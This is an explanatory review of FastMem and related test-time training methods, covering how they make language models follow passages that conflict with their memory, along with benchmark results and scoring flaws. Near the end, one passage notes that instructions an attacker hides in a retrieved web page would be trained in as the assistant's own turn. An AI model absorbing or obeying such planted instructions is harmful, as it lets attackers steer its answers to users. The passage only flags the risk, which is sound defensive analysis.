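FastMem works in four steps:

1. A program puts the passage into the model's chat format as if the assistant had written it. The text consists of a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the passage, and a marker that ends the turn. The question is absent.
2. The model processes this text once, and the program stores the vector that enters the last FFN at each token.
3. The program trains the last FFN on the stored vectors for several passes and leaves every other weight alone.
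4. The model receives an ordinary prompt, with instructions, the passage and the question, and answers using the altered FFN.

Zhu and colleagues train the model separately for each test item. The training doesn't use the question, so one update could in principle be used for several questions about the same passage.

FastMem needs little compute because it stores the vectors that enter the last FFN. Normally, each training pass runs the text through every layer and then works backwards to compute the gradients. But nothing before the last FFN changes, so these vectors are the same on every pass. The program only has to recompute the last FFN and the output layer, which turns the final vector into a probability for every token. An FFN of the size worked out earlier, 134 million weights, makes up less than 2% of an 8-billion-weight model.

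With an input of 2,500 tokens and eight A800 graphics processors, the training took 1.7 seconds for Llama 3 8B and 4.9 seconds for the 70B version, and it needed no more memory than ordinary answering. Zhu and colleagues say this is about as long as generating 15 to 30 tokens. Llama 3 8B took 0.17 seconds to read the prompt and 0.058 seconds to write each token. The training would therefore lengthen the time for a ten-token answer from 0.75 to about 2.4 seconds, but for a 400-token summary only from 23 to 25 seconds.

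### Two losses that pull against each other

The first part of the training objective is the ordinary next-token loss on the passage. The second part penalises the model for moving away from its original predictions. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) × log( P(v) / Q(v) )

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. It also depends on the order of the two. FastMem puts the original model first, so the penalty is heaviest when training makes a token that the original model favoured very improbable. The full objective is

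total loss = −Σ log P_new(token | earlier tokens) + λ × Σ KL(P_old ‖ P_new)

Both sums run over the positions in the passage, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose the original model predicts the word after "Olympic bronze medallist" in the altered passage about the Indian campaign, giving "Sakshi" a probability of 0.90, "Tamara" 0.01 and everything else 0.09, with "everything else" treated as a single token. The table compares three possible outcomes of training, again with invented numbers.

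| Tamara | Sakshi | Others | Next-token loss | KL divergence | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 4.605 | 0 | 4.605 | 4.605 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.693 | 0.638 | 1.331 | 0.757 |
| 0.99 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 4.504 | 4.514 | 0.460 |

The next-token loss alone would push the probability of "Tamara" to 1. With λ at 1, near-certainty about "Tamara" gives almost as high a total loss as no training, and the middle row has by far the lowest total loss. With λ at 0.1, the last row has the lowest total loss.

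If training could set the probabilities at this one position freely, the total would be lowest when

P_new(Tamara) = (1 + λ × P_old(Tamara)) / (1 + λ)

This gives 0.505 for λ = 1, 0.91 for λ = 0.1 and 0.99 for λ = 0.01. The penalty limits how certain the model should become about a name it found surprising. Real training may not reach these values, because the model uses the same weights at every position in the passage and training stops after a fixed number of passes.

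Zhu and colleagues tried λ values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, learning rates (step sizes) from one millionth to thirty millionths, and 10, 20 or 50 passes. For question answering, they chose the settings on Natural Questions and reused them for all other tests, so they did not tune the method on the knowledge conflicts in NQ-SWAP.

### Does the penalty prevent forgetting?

The penalty is meant to stop the model from overfitting the passage and losing its general command of language. In their ablations (experiments that change one part of a method at a time), Zhu and colleagues varied the number of layers, passes and examples but not the penalty, so its contribution to FastMem is unknown. Evidence on such penalties from ordinary fine-tuning, which lasts far longer, is mixed.

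The best support comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025). They trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones and to classify pictures of clothing, trained it further on the digits alone, and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing. The KL divergence between the old and new models on the digits, with the old model first as in FastMem, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The equivalent figure for language models was 71%. When they chose the digit labels to minimise the divergence, the network forgot less than with any other method they tried, which suggests that the divergence contributes to forgetting.

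*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found the same relationship on one collection of new facts, but often the reverse on a biomedical collection. Each correlation came from only six training runs.

Adding a penalty to the training is a more direct test, but those results also conflict. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), a KL penalty greatly reduced forgetting in LoRA training with little loss of learning. It worked best when combined with replay, which mixes older kinds of training text with the new. In *Towards Continual Learning* (2026), which trained Qwen3 8B on financial and scientific questions, weak penalties left forgetting almost unchanged, while stronger ones could hinder learning without restoring the lost skills. That experiment put the new model first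 in the KL divergence. The order affects which changes are penalised, so it may explain part of the disagreement.

FastMem depends less on its penalty than these methods do, because the altered model only has to answer about one passage. But the penalty compares the old and new models only at positions in the passage, so the objective does not measure how the model behaves when it reads the question or writes the answer.

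### Why only the last feed-forward network

Zhu and colleagues give three reasons for training the last FFN. Earlier research linked FFNs to stored knowledge, methods for editing single facts often alter the last few FFNs, and accuracy was highest when they trained only the last block. They suspect a larger set of weights overfits a short text too easily. Training earlier layers too would lose much of the saving from the stored vectors.

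This choice also limits what the training can do, because the attention heads all come before the last FFN and are left unchanged. On the passage about the Indian campaign, training adjusts the last FFN's response to the vector computed after "Olympic bronze medallist" so that "Tamara" becomes more probable. When the model later answers the question, it produces the name after different words, such as "The answer is:". The adjustment helps only to the extent that the vector computed after those words resembles the one from the passage. The two plausibly are similar, since both precede the same ambassador's name, but the training objective does nothing to make them so.

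### Chat markers and knowing when to stop

When Zhu and colleagues trained chat models on plain text, as in pre-training, the models gave chaotic replies. They think such training disrupts the model's grasp of the chat format, in which special markers show who is speaking and where each turn ends. A few dozen passes over text without markers would teach the model to continue a document instead of answering a user. They found that presenting the passage as the assistant's own turn worked best.

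*The Future of Facts* (2026) also reports that training chat models without the chat format badly damaged their ability to follow instructions. Its solution was to present each training sentence as a user message with no assistant turn. Jiang and colleagues found that even a base model struggled to keep to a question-and-answer format after several passes over raw documents, so they added 64 question-answer pairs to the training text. These experiments support keeping the format during training, but they don't show whose turn the passage should occupy.

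FastMem's next-token loss excludes the markers, except the one that ends the turn. Without that marker, no position in the training text would teach the model to stop. Zhu and colleagues include it so that the model doesn't generate text endlessly when it answers.

The same template can include instructions as well as passages. Qwen 1.5 4B often ignored the required answer format, so Zhu and colleagues added the formatting instruction to the text this model memorised.

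### Amplifying what the training changed

Zhu and colleagues also tested a variant that compares the trained model with the original one as it writes. It adapts contrastive decoding, a technique that favours words to which a strong model gives more probability than a weak one. In this case the strong model is the one that has memorised the passage:

P_final = softmax( (1 + α) × log P_new − α × log P_old )

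The softmax function turns the scores back into probabilities that sum to 1, and α sets the strength of the contrast. Zhu and colleagues tried values from 0.5 to 2. The formula gives each word a weight of P_new × (P_new / P_old)^α, which raises the weight of words that training made more probable and lowers the weight of those it made less probable.

Suppose that, with the passage in the prompt, the original model gives "Sakshi" a probability of 0.60 as the start of its answer, "Tamara" 0.30 and everything else 0.10. After training, "Sakshi" is at 0.48 and "Tamara" at 0.42, so the model still gives the memorised answer, "Sakshi". With α at 1, the weights are 0.48²/0.60 = 0.384 for "Sakshi", 0.42²/0.30 = 0.588 for "Tamara" and 0.1 for the rest. Dividing by their sum gives "Tamara" a probability of 0.55 and "Sakshi" 0.36, so the answer changes to "Tamara".

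Zhu and colleagues intended the contrast partly to reduce overfitting, but it can also make overfitting worse, because the formula amplifies every change from training, whether or not it is relevant to the question. If training raised the probability of an irrelevant word from 0.001 to 0.02, the word's weight would be 0.02²/0.001 = 0.4, slightly more than that of "Sakshi".

The extra computation can be small because the old and new models differ only in the last FFN, so they could share one run through the earlier layers and repeat only the last step. A second variant, based on DoLa, contrasts the trained model's final prediction with one read from an earlier layer. Context-aware decoding requires no training and uses the same formula as the first variant to compare predictions with and without the passage.

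### Later methods that train on the input

Other researchers have since lowered a model's loss on its input for different purposes. The table shows how their methods differ from FastMem.

| Method | Training text | What it updates | Steps | Use of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastMem | One passage | The last FFN | 10 to 50 passes | One test item |
| Test-Time Learning | A whole set of test questions | LoRA adapters | About one per question | The whole set |
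| SLOT | One full prompt | One vector before the output layer | 3 | One prompt |
| Xu and colleagues | One full prompt | LoRA adapters in the attention layers | Up to 5 | One prompt |

Test-Time Learning, the method of Hu and colleagues, adapts a model to a subject such as agriculture or medicine by training it on the test questions without their answers. The training therefore supplies no new facts of the kind a passage contains. The method leaves out questions with a perplexity below about 20 and weights the rest in proportion to their perplexity, which measures how much a question surprises the model. This selection added little. On geography questions, training raised Llama 3 8B's overlap with the reference answers from 0.245 to 0.319, and selecting questions raised it only to 0.321.

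Hu and colleagues keep the update for thousands of questions, which makes forgetting a greater danger than in FastMem, so they chose LoRA adapters. After training on the specialist questions, a model with adapters kept more of its skill at school mathematics than one with every weight trained. The gains in overlap are harder to interpret, because scores rise with similar wording and, as Xu and colleagues note, depend heavily on style. The model may have learned how answers in the field usually sound. Style can't be the whole explanation, since Llama 3 8B also improved from 76.1% to 80.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that Hu and colleagues graded by exact match.

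*SLOT* (2025) trains even fewer parameters than FastMem. It adds a single vector to the model's final internal state, just before the output layer, and trains only that vector on the prompt, including the question. Because everything before the vector is frozen, the program can store the final states and reuse them, much as FastMem does. On 30 mathematics problems, five training steps increased the total time by only about 8%.

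SLOT adds the same vector at every position, so it raises or lowers each word's score by a fixed amount throughout the answer. To make "Tamara" more probable after "bronze medallist", it must raise the score of "Tamara" everywhere. The output of FastMem's FFN depends on the vector it receives, so training can raise the name's score in one context and leave it unchanged in another. FastMem is therefore better suited to learning what a passage states, while SLOT's effect is closer to making certain words more or less likely overall.

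SLOT's changes on GSM8K fit this description. It made words such as "reasoning" and "think" more likely, and it suppressed the end-of-text token most. FastMem trains on an end marker to stop its answers from running on, whereas suppressing the marker in SLOT may have helped by prolonging the reasoning. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy rose from 57.5% to 66.2%, but the model also got better at following the required format, which may account for some of the gain. When Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) reran SLOT for *Beyond Confidence*, it improved the average score on five reasoning tests by 8.0 points for Qwen2.5-Math 7B but by only 1.7 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Their own method, which trains a short prefix to make the model stably confident, gained 17.2 and 3.7 points. None of these tests involved a passage that contradicted the model's memory.

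Xu and colleagues kept training on one prompt but replaced the fixed step size that had caused the damage. A small additional network uses a summary of the prompt to set the step size for each layer at each step. It usually set a large first step and much smaller ones afterwards, and step sizes in neighbouring layers could differ by orders of magnitude. On SQuAD, five steps of fixed size had lowered the small Llama's score, but five steps sized by the network raised it from 0.708 to 0.735. Unlike FastMem, this method requires about 30,000 examples with correct answers to train the additional network. Results were less consistent on questions without a passage, where the same Llama's score fell from 0.277 to 0.251.

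## What FastMem changed in the answers

FastMem made chat models follow altered passages 3 to 12 percentage points more often and left their accuracy on ordinary passages almost unchanged. Zhu and colleagues also report larger gains, but those come mostly from combining FastMem with worked examples or a contrastive decoding method. They tested two sizes of Llama 3 and three of Qwen 1.5, all 2024 models.

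### FastMem on its own

The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training, with the passage in the prompt both times. NQ-SWAP and MemoTrap are the two conflict tests. NQ is Natural Questions with unaltered passages, and HotpotQA contains questions that require combining several facts from the text.

| Model | NQ-SWAP | MemoTrap | NQ | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 59.1 → 71.5 | 77.9 → 86.1 | 84.5 → 86.3 | 67.1 → 67.1 |
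| Llama 3 70B | 63.0 → 74.6 | 76.1 → 79.5 | 87.3 → 89.2 | 73.1 → 75.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 71.9 → 74.7 | 88.8 → 91.7 | 82.9 → 82.6 | 60.2 → 59.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 69.9 → 75.6 | 83.4 → 91.4 | 86.2 → 86.0 | 65.0 → 65.2 |

The difference between a model's scores on NQ and NQ-SWAP roughly measures how much the swapped answers lower its score. FastMem reduced this difference from 25.4 points to 14.8 for Llama 3 8B, and from 11.0 to 7.9 for Qwen 1.5 7B. Training is unlikely to remove it completely, because Longpre and colleagues' human reader also did worse on swapped passages.

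Zhu and colleagues suggest that larger and stronger models benefit more. The two Qwen models fit this on both conflict tests, but the Llama models don't. The 8B version gained slightly more than the 70B version on NQ-SWAP and more than twice as much on MemoTrap. The larger Llama gained more only on NQ and HotpotQA. Four models from two families are too few to show a trend with size.

FastMem's gains on MemoTrap may come from making certain words more likely rather than from better reading. In one item, the instruction is to write a quote that ends in "rich", and the model must complete "Fortune favors the" with either "brave" or "rich". FastMem trains the model on the instruction, which contains "rich" but not "brave". If this training makes "rich" more likely in general, the model's score rises even if it follows the instruction no better. An instruction that mentioned both words would better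 test whether the model follows it.

A swapped passage contains many names and numbers besides the answer, so making all its words more likely would help less on NQ-SWAP. Even on NQ-SWAP, Zhu and colleagues only compared a model given the passage in its prompt with the same model also trained on the passage. They did not ask the trained models questions without the passage, so their results don't show how much of its content the last FFN had stored. They also did not train a model on an unrelated passage of the same length, which would have shown whether the content of the training text matters.

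### Where the larger published figures come from

According to the abstract, FastMem raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on NQ-SWAP from 59.1% to 71.6%. The 71.6% comes from the variant that contrasts the trained model with the original one. FastMem alone reached 71.5%, so the choice of variant makes no practical difference for this result.

On MemoTrap, FastMem alone raised the same model's score from 77.9% to 86.1%. With two worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 96.8% without FastMem and 97.2% with it. Zhu and colleagues report the improvement as a rise from 77.9% to 97.2%, which combines the effects of FastMem and the examples. Another version of the paper gives the improved score as 89.3%, a figure from the DoLa variant, which uses a prediction from an earlier layer. For Qwen 1.5 14B, two examples gave 96.7% with or without FastMem.

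Llama 3 8B's reported gain on HotpotQA, from 67.1% to 69.3%, comes from the contrastive variant, which also lowered the model's accuracy on NQ from 84.5% to 81.0%. The variant with worked examples did worse on ordinary questions, with 78.0% on NQ and 63.4% on HotpotQA. No variant scores best on every test, and a user has to choose one before knowing whether the passage conflicts with the model's memory. FastMem alone is the safest choice for this model, since it improved three scores and left the fourth unchanged.

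### Worked examples and context-aware decoding

Other methods for getting a model to follow its passage include putting worked examples in the prompt and context-aware decoding, which favours words that the passage makes more likely. The next table compares these methods with FastMem on NQ-SWAP.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen 1.5 7B | Qwen 1.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage in the prompt | 59.1 | 63.0 | 71.9 | 69.9 |
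| Two worked examples | 66.0 | 71.2 | 70.6 | 75.6 |
| Context-aware decoding | 69.1 | 72.2 | 70.0 | 72.5 |
| FastMem alone | 71.5 | 74.6 | 74.7 | 75.6 |
| FastMem and two examples | 69.4 | 78.9 | 73.6 | 78.4 |
| FastMem and contrast | 71.6 | 77.9 | 75.2 | 74.6 |

Putting two examples in the prompt achieved much of what FastMem did. The examples matched FastMem's score on Qwen 1.5 14B, came within 3.4 points of it on Llama 3 70B, and lowered the score only for Qwen 1.5 7B. Combining the two methods helped the larger models, taking Llama 3 70B to 78.9%, but left both smaller models below FastMem alone, possibly because small models get more confused by a longer prompt.

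Zhu and colleagues searched unusually hard for good examples. They drew 200 random sets of one, two or three, found that two usually worked best, and kept the pair that scored highest on held-out questions. An ordinary user would probably pick worse ones. But once someone has found a good pair, they can reuse it for every later question, whereas FastMem has to train on each new passage.

FastMem alone beat context-aware decoding on NQ-SWAP for all four models, by 2.4 to 4.7 points. On MemoTrap, context-aware decoding was ahead for all four, by 0.6 to 6.3 points. The two methods differed most clearly on HotpotQA, where context-aware decoding lowered Qwen 1.5 7B from 60.2% to 42.9% and the 14B version from 65.0% to 53.4%, while FastMem changed either model's original score by less than one point. DoLa alone had almost no effect on NQ-SWAP.

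### Failures of format

Some of these differences may reflect how the models presented their answers. The models were prompted to begin with "The answer is:", and a program searched the text after that phrase for the correct answer. Qwen 1.5 4B often left the phrase out. Asked who voiced Max in *A Goofy Movie*, it replied "Jason Marsden", which is correct according to the unaltered passage, but the program could not extract an answer and scored it as wrong. After training, the model put the phrase before the same name, and the program scored it as correct.

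The table shows this model's results on NQ-SWAP, as percentages, when FastMem's training text included the format instruction. The last column is calculated from the first two.

| Method | Wrong format | Correct, all replies | Correct, replies in the right format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage in the prompt | 34.9 | 40.0 | 61.4 |
| One worked example | 57.8 | 25.1 | 59.5 |
| Context-aware decoding | 81.8 | 12.2 | 67.0 |
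| FastMem alone | 29.5 | 48.9 | 69.4 |
| FastMem and contrast | 25.5 | 51.8 | 69.5 |

The published drop in format failures, from 34.9% to 25.5%, is again a result for the contrastive variant. FastMem alone reduced them to 29.5%. Before FastMem, the model was 61.4% accurate when it used the right format. If that figure had stayed the same and only the format had improved, total accuracy would have risen from 40.0% to about 43.3%. It rose to 48.9%, so roughly a third of the gain came from format and the rest from better answers. This split is approximate because the questions on which the model gets the format wrong may be harder or easier than the others.

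With context-aware decoding, only 12.2% of this model's answers were correct, but 67.0% of its answers in the required format were. The formula may make a model skip the format's opening phrase. Suppose the model gives "The" as its first word a probability of 0.6 with the passage and 0.9 without it, and gives the name in the passage 0.3 and 0.001. With α at 1, the weights are 0.6²/0.9 = 0.4 for "The" and 0.3²/0.001 = 90 for the name, so the model starts with the name and fails the format check.

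Zhu and colleagues published failure rates only for the 4B model. Missing phrases could therefore also explain some of the 17 points that Qwen 1.5 7B lost on HotpotQA with context-aware decoding, and some of FastMem's advantage over that method elsewhere.

### Summaries

Zhu and colleagues also had Llama 3 8B summarise news articles from CNN-DM in three sentences, articles from XSum in one, and WikiHow guides in a few short steps. They scored the summaries with FactKB, an automatic measure of whether the people, things and relations in a summary agree with its source. They tuned the training settings separately on each collection.

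| Method | CNN-DM | XSum | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | 98.6 | 63.5 | 33.6 |
| Context-aware decoding | 95.5 | 67.0 | 54.3 |
| FastMem alone | 98.8 | 71.0 | 43.9 |
| FastMem and contrast | 98.7 | 71.8 | 50.9 |
| FastMem and DoLa | 98.6 | 75.8 | 37.7 |

The consistency score on CNN-DM had almost no room to improve. FastMem raised it by 7.5 and 10.3 points on the other two collections, although context-aware decoding did much better on WikiHow. Overlap with summaries written by people hardly changed. On XSum it fell slightly, from 0.200 to 0.195, and to 0.187 with the DoLa variant, which had the best consistency score. These scores can't rule out that the model was copying more of the article, which reduces factual errors without necessarily improving the summary.

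### Signs of overfitting

Llama 3 8B did best when Zhu and colleagues trained only its last block, and they think training more blocks led to overfitting. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) also discusses the risk of overfitting to a handful of examples. Its method updates only LoRA adapters, on the grounds that full training is resource-intensive and unstable. Zhu and colleagues suggest using adapters to extend FastMem to more layers, but did not try it.

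Accuracy rose with the number of training passes until about the tenth, then levelled off while perplexity kept falling. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 1.5 7B both followed this pattern on MemoTrap. The early rise fits the idea that a model answers better when its perplexity on the passage is lower, but the later passes show that lower perplexity doesn't guarantee better answers. Even the early rise doesn't prove that the fall in perplexity improved accuracy, because more training also changes the weights in other ways.

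In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained a single copy of the last FFN on up to 16 test items at once. As the number of items grew, accuracy on NQ-SWAP fell, probably because the passages competed for the same weights, but it stayed above the untrained model's. Accuracy on MemoTrap rose. The researchers think the extra text prevented overfitting, since each MemoTrap instruction is only one short sentence.

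FastMem may also improve the MemoTrap score by teaching the model what kind of task this is, in addition to strengthening its memory of one instruction. Sixteen instructions to end a quote with a particular word may work much as worked examples do, and two worked examples were enough to raise Llama 3 8B's score to 96.8%.

If a service batches requests from many people and all their passages share one altered FFN, accuracy on conflicting passages falls. Giving each passage its own copy of the FFN would avoid this, but Zhu and colleagues mention it only as a possible extension.

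### Which replies count as correct

In the question-answering tests, the model must extract the span of the passage that best answers the question. This rewards copying, and FastMem trains the model to reproduce the passage as its own turn in the conversation. The tests therefore can't distinguish a better understanding of the passage from a greater tendency to repeat it. Zhu and colleagues say that the required format stops a model from raising its score by blindly repeating the passage. But the format doesn't limit what follows "The answer is:", as the reply that copied a whole sentence about conscription shows.

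In a stranger case, the question was when "Theme from *A Summer Place*" came out. The altered passage mentions only that a cover version by Percy Faith was a number one hit in 1990. Before training, Llama 3 70B replied that the passage did not give the date, and the program marked this wrong. After training, the model gave the same answer but also mentioned the 1990 hit. The program found "1990" in the reply and marked it correct, although neither reply answered the question.

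Zhu and colleagues print four NQ-SWAP examples in which FastMem turned a wrong answer into a right one. In two of them, about conscription and the Percy Faith hit, the improved reply doesn't give the swapped answer as its own. Four chosen examples can't show how common this is. Zhu and colleagues say they checked the scoring by hand, but they don't report how many of the 12 points Llama 3 8B gained came from such replies.

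Some of the original errors weren't memorised answers. In one altered passage, the fourth season of the television drama *Chicago Fire* has 775 episodes. Llama 3 8B answered "1" before training and "775" after it. The first answer was unlikely to be a memory, because the season ran from October to May. FastMem corrected a reading error here, so the example provides little evidence about whether it can override memory. Longpre and colleagues' memorisation ratio would have distinguished reading errors from memorised answers, but Zhu and colleagues report only accuracy.

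The fourth example is a real conflict, because the altered cast list of *A Goofy Movie* replaces Jason Marsden with "Edgar". Before training, Llama 3 70B gave Marsden's name, with a note that the passage did not mention him and that the answer relied on external sources. After training, it copied the line crediting Edgar. FastMem is meant to produce this change, but here the model went from a true answer that included its source to repeating a falsehood without comment.

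### Other measurements on the same and newer models

The scores also depend on the set-up. *DeCoRe* (2024) tested the same two Llama 3 models on NQ-SWAP, counting a reply as correct if it contained the right answer anywhere. It tested context-aware decoding but not FastMem. Its own method compares the model's predictions with and without the attention heads that retrieve information from the prompt.

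| Condition | 8B, Zhu and colleagues | 8B, *DeCoRe* | 70B, Zhu and colleagues | 70B, *DeCoRe* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage in the prompt | 59.1 | 60.6 | 63.0 | 76.1 |
| Context-aware decoding | 69.1 | 74.2 | 72.2 | 84.7 |
| FastMem alone | 71.5 | – | 74.6 | – |

In *DeCoRe*'s set-up, the 70B model scored higher without any special method than it did after FastMem training in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. Different prompts and passages could explain this, so we can't use the scores to rank the two methods. But they suggest that, even without FastMem training, the 70B model was better at following altered passages than the 63.0% score implies.

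Context-aware decoding also looks better in *DeCoRe*. It raised the 8B model's score by 13.6 points, slightly more than FastMem did in its own test, and did not lower accuracy on ordinary questions. *DeCoRe*'s more lenient scoring may partly explain this, since a correct name would count without the opening phrase. Zhu and colleagues also tuned each method on unaltered passages. For Llama 3 8B, contrasting predictions lowered accuracy on those passages, so this tuning probably selected a contrast too weak to do well on NQ-SWAP.

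The improvement measured on summaries also depends on the model's unaided score. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, context-aware decoding raised Llama 3 8B's FactKB score on XSum by 3.5 points, from 63.5% to about 67%. In *DeCoRe*, it raised the score by 19.6 points, from 47.6% to about 67%.

Adjusting the last FFN might be enough to change the word the model chooses if the model has often already located the passage's answer but not used it. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) found signs of this in an attention head that still concentrated on the swapped answer in the passage when the model gave the memorised one. Adding the text that the head pointed to as a hint in the prompt improved performance by up to 9% on tests including NQ-SWAP, for Llama 3 8B and the older Vicuna models. The experiment didn't involve FastMem.

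There seems to be no published replication of FastMem on newer models. A May 2026 entry in Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, a catalogue of open-source projects, shows that the FastMem code last changed in October 2024 and that nobody had forked it on GitHub. Current models still often fail on longer altered passages, so FastMem might still have errors to correct, but its effect on these models is unknown.

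The nearest evidence comes from *SLOT*, which trains one vector on the prompt. It tested this method on 12 models, most of them newer, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 families. On three tests of mathematics and science, training improved 29 of the 36 scores, left two unchanged and lowered five. The largest gains were on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, where each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. With the default step size, the smallest DeepSeek model's correct answers ranged from ten after one training step to seven after five, compared with eight without training. So brief training on the input can still help newer models, but these tests contain no conflicting passages.

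### When the training time pays off

FastMem is more efficient than many decoding methods, as Zhu and colleagues say, but only for longer answers. Once training is over, the model writes its answer at normal speed. Context-aware decoding needs no training but runs the model twice for each token, once with the passage and once without. If both runs take equally long, FastMem makes up the 1.67 seconds it spent training Llama 3 8B on 2,500 tokens only after about 29 tokens of the answer. For the 70B model, it takes about 17 tokens. Most answers in the question-answering tests are shorter than that, because they are a single name, date or number.

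Worked examples take even less time for short answers, since two examples of 2,500 tokens each would add only about a third of a second to the 8B model's reading time. The experiments used inputs of at most 7,500 tokens, and Zhu and colleagues warn that longer ones may make the training too slow for real-time use.

### What the tests leave out

Zhu and colleagues read a few hundred replies and noticed no difference in fluency, coherence or length after training. This is reasonable evidence that FastMem doesn't usually produce garbled text, but weak evidence about forgetting, because a model can lose facts and still write fluently. The check could also miss rare damage. Even if none of 300 replies contained a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1%.

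The stable scores on NQ and HotpotQA also don't show whether the model forgot anything, since it could answer by reading the passage it was given. To test for forgetting, researchers would have to ask the altered model about unrelated facts, as they do in tests of locality.

Discarding the update after each answer keeps any damage from reaching later questions, but it does not protect the answer produced while the update is in place. Suppose the passage names Sakshi Malik as the campaign's ambassador and a user asks which sport the ambassador competes in. The model has to combine the name from the passage with a fact from its earlier training, that Malik is a wrestler. If training on the passage has made that fact harder to retrieve, the answer may be wrong. Questions that can be answered by copying from the passage would not reveal this damage.

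Discarding the update also doesn't help when the passage itself is wrong. Zhu and colleagues don't address this case because they assume passages are accurate. They expect it to be hard to make a model both more faithful to its passage and more resistant to bad passages, and they designed FastMem only to improve faithfulness.

Zhu and colleagues also assume that instructions in the training text are harmless, and warn that harmful ones could cause unexpected behaviour. The chat format may add to this risk, because if an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, FastMem trains the model on it as part of the assistant's own turn. They suggest screening the text for harmful instructions before training, but they don't test such a filter or an attack.

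## Adapters trained on retrieved passages, with and without the text in the prompt

Research on Parametric RAG has tested adapters without the passage in the prompt, which the FastMem experiments did not do. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) usually means fetching documents relevant to a question and putting them in the prompt. In *Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Su, Yan and colleagues (2025) proposed instead turning each document into a LoRA adapter and attaching the relevant adapters to the model for each question. These adapters hold few of a passage's facts on their own. When the passage is also in the prompt, they make models follow it more often, even when it is false, but it is unclear whether an adapter has to come from that particular passage to have this effect.

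### From document to adapter

The preparation takes place before anyone asks a question:

1. The model rewrites a document once in different words.
2. It writes three questions about the document, with answers.
3. A program joins the rewritten document, one question and its answer into a single string, and does this for each question.
4. The program trains a new adapter on these strings and stores it.

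When a question arrives, a search program picks the three most relevant documents. The system adds their adapters together and attaches the sum to the model, which then answers from the question alone. A weight matrix W in an FFN becomes

W′ = W + α × (B₁·A₁ + B₂·A₂ + B₃·A₃)

where α is a fixed scaling factor. The training loss is the ordinary next-token loss, summed over the document, the question and the answer in each string. Su and colleagues attach adapters of rank 2 to the FFNs of every layer and train them for a single pass, with a learning rate of 0.0003 and a scaling factor of 32.

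Parametric RAG trains an adapter for each document in advance and reuses it for every later question that retrieves that document, whereas FastMem trains for a few seconds once the passage has arrived. Parametric RAG also trains its adapters on questions and answers, which FastMem's training text does not contain.

Su and colleagues added the rewriting and the questions because Allen-Zhu and Li, like Jiang and colleagues, had found a gap between memorising a document and using its facts. The altered passage about the Indian campaign shows how this gap can arise. Tamara Drasin's name comes before the campaign's, so the next-token loss trains the model to produce the campaign's name after hers. A question that mentions the campaign and asks for the person requires the opposite order. A rewrite such as "The campaign's ambassador is Tamara Drasin" provides that order, and a question-answer pair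 provides the form in which a user will ask.

In tests on two small models, training on the document alone gave consistently poor results. Adding either the rewrite or the questions helped, and the questions helped more.

However, the format of the training strings may limit what the questions teach. Each answer follows the document in the same string, so the model can lower the loss on the answer by copying "Drasin" from the document instead of recalling it. Copying gives the model practice in reading a supplied passage, but it has to recall the name when it uses the adapter without the text.

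### Early results and a faster variant

Su and colleagues tested the method on four collections of questions, most of which require combining several facts. They scored the answers with F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. The table gives the scores for Llama 3 8B, multiplied by 100.

| Test | Text only | Weights only | Text plus weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 33.7 | 39.3 | 42.6 |
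| HotpotQA | 22.8 | 35.6 | 45.6 |
| PopQA | 16.1 | 24.1 | 30.6 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 35.5 | 45.4 | 47.3 |

On these figures, a model does better with adapters than with the documents in its prompt. Putting the rewrites and question-answer pairs into the prompt did not produce the same gain, so the extra text alone can't explain it. But training may also have taught the model how to phrase its answers. Su and colleagues also tried training the adapter on 600 questions from the same collections, none of them test questions, before training it on the document. This raised the weights-only score on ComplexWebQuestions from 45.4 to 55.9, slightly more than the gain from text only to weights only. They attribute the improvement partly to learned output formats.

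Training an adapter for every document is slow. Tan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation for Test-time Knowledge Enhancement*, train a small network to produce adapters directly, an approach that the later system Doc-to-LoRA also takes. The language model reads the document, and the small network receives the vector at its last token together with a layer number. From these it computes the two adapter matrices for each part of that layer's FFN. Its training loss has three parts:

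loss = prediction loss + 100 × squared difference between adapters + 0.01 × KL divergence

Tan and colleagues trained their adapter generator on 4,800 examples, using a loss with three parts. The first is Su and colleagues' loss on the document and its questions. The other two push the generated adapter to resemble an ordinarily trained one in its weights and in the word probabilities it gives. After this training, Qwen2.5 1.5B took 0.75 seconds to answer a question with a generated adapter, including the time to generate it, compared with 1.20 seconds with the documents in its prompt.

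Generating adapters is faster than training them but loses some detail. Without the text in the prompt, Llama 3 8B averaged 36.2 with generated adapters and 41.0 with trained ones. On PopQA, which asks for single facts about named subjects, it scored 13.6 with generated adapters and 26.1 with trained ones, probably because a single vector can't hold every name and date in a document. With the text also in the prompt, generated adapters averaged 43.7, slightly more than the 42.6 for trained ones.

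Tan and colleagues also say that their method resolves knowledge conflicts, but they offer little evidence for this. In their worked example, the question is which of two films had the director who was born first, and the answer they give as correct is a third film. Their baseline may also be unreliable. Llama 3 8B averaged 31.9 without any documents and 30.9 with three of them in its prompt, so either the search program fetched poor documents or the scoring missed correct answers.

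### Why F1 favoured short answers

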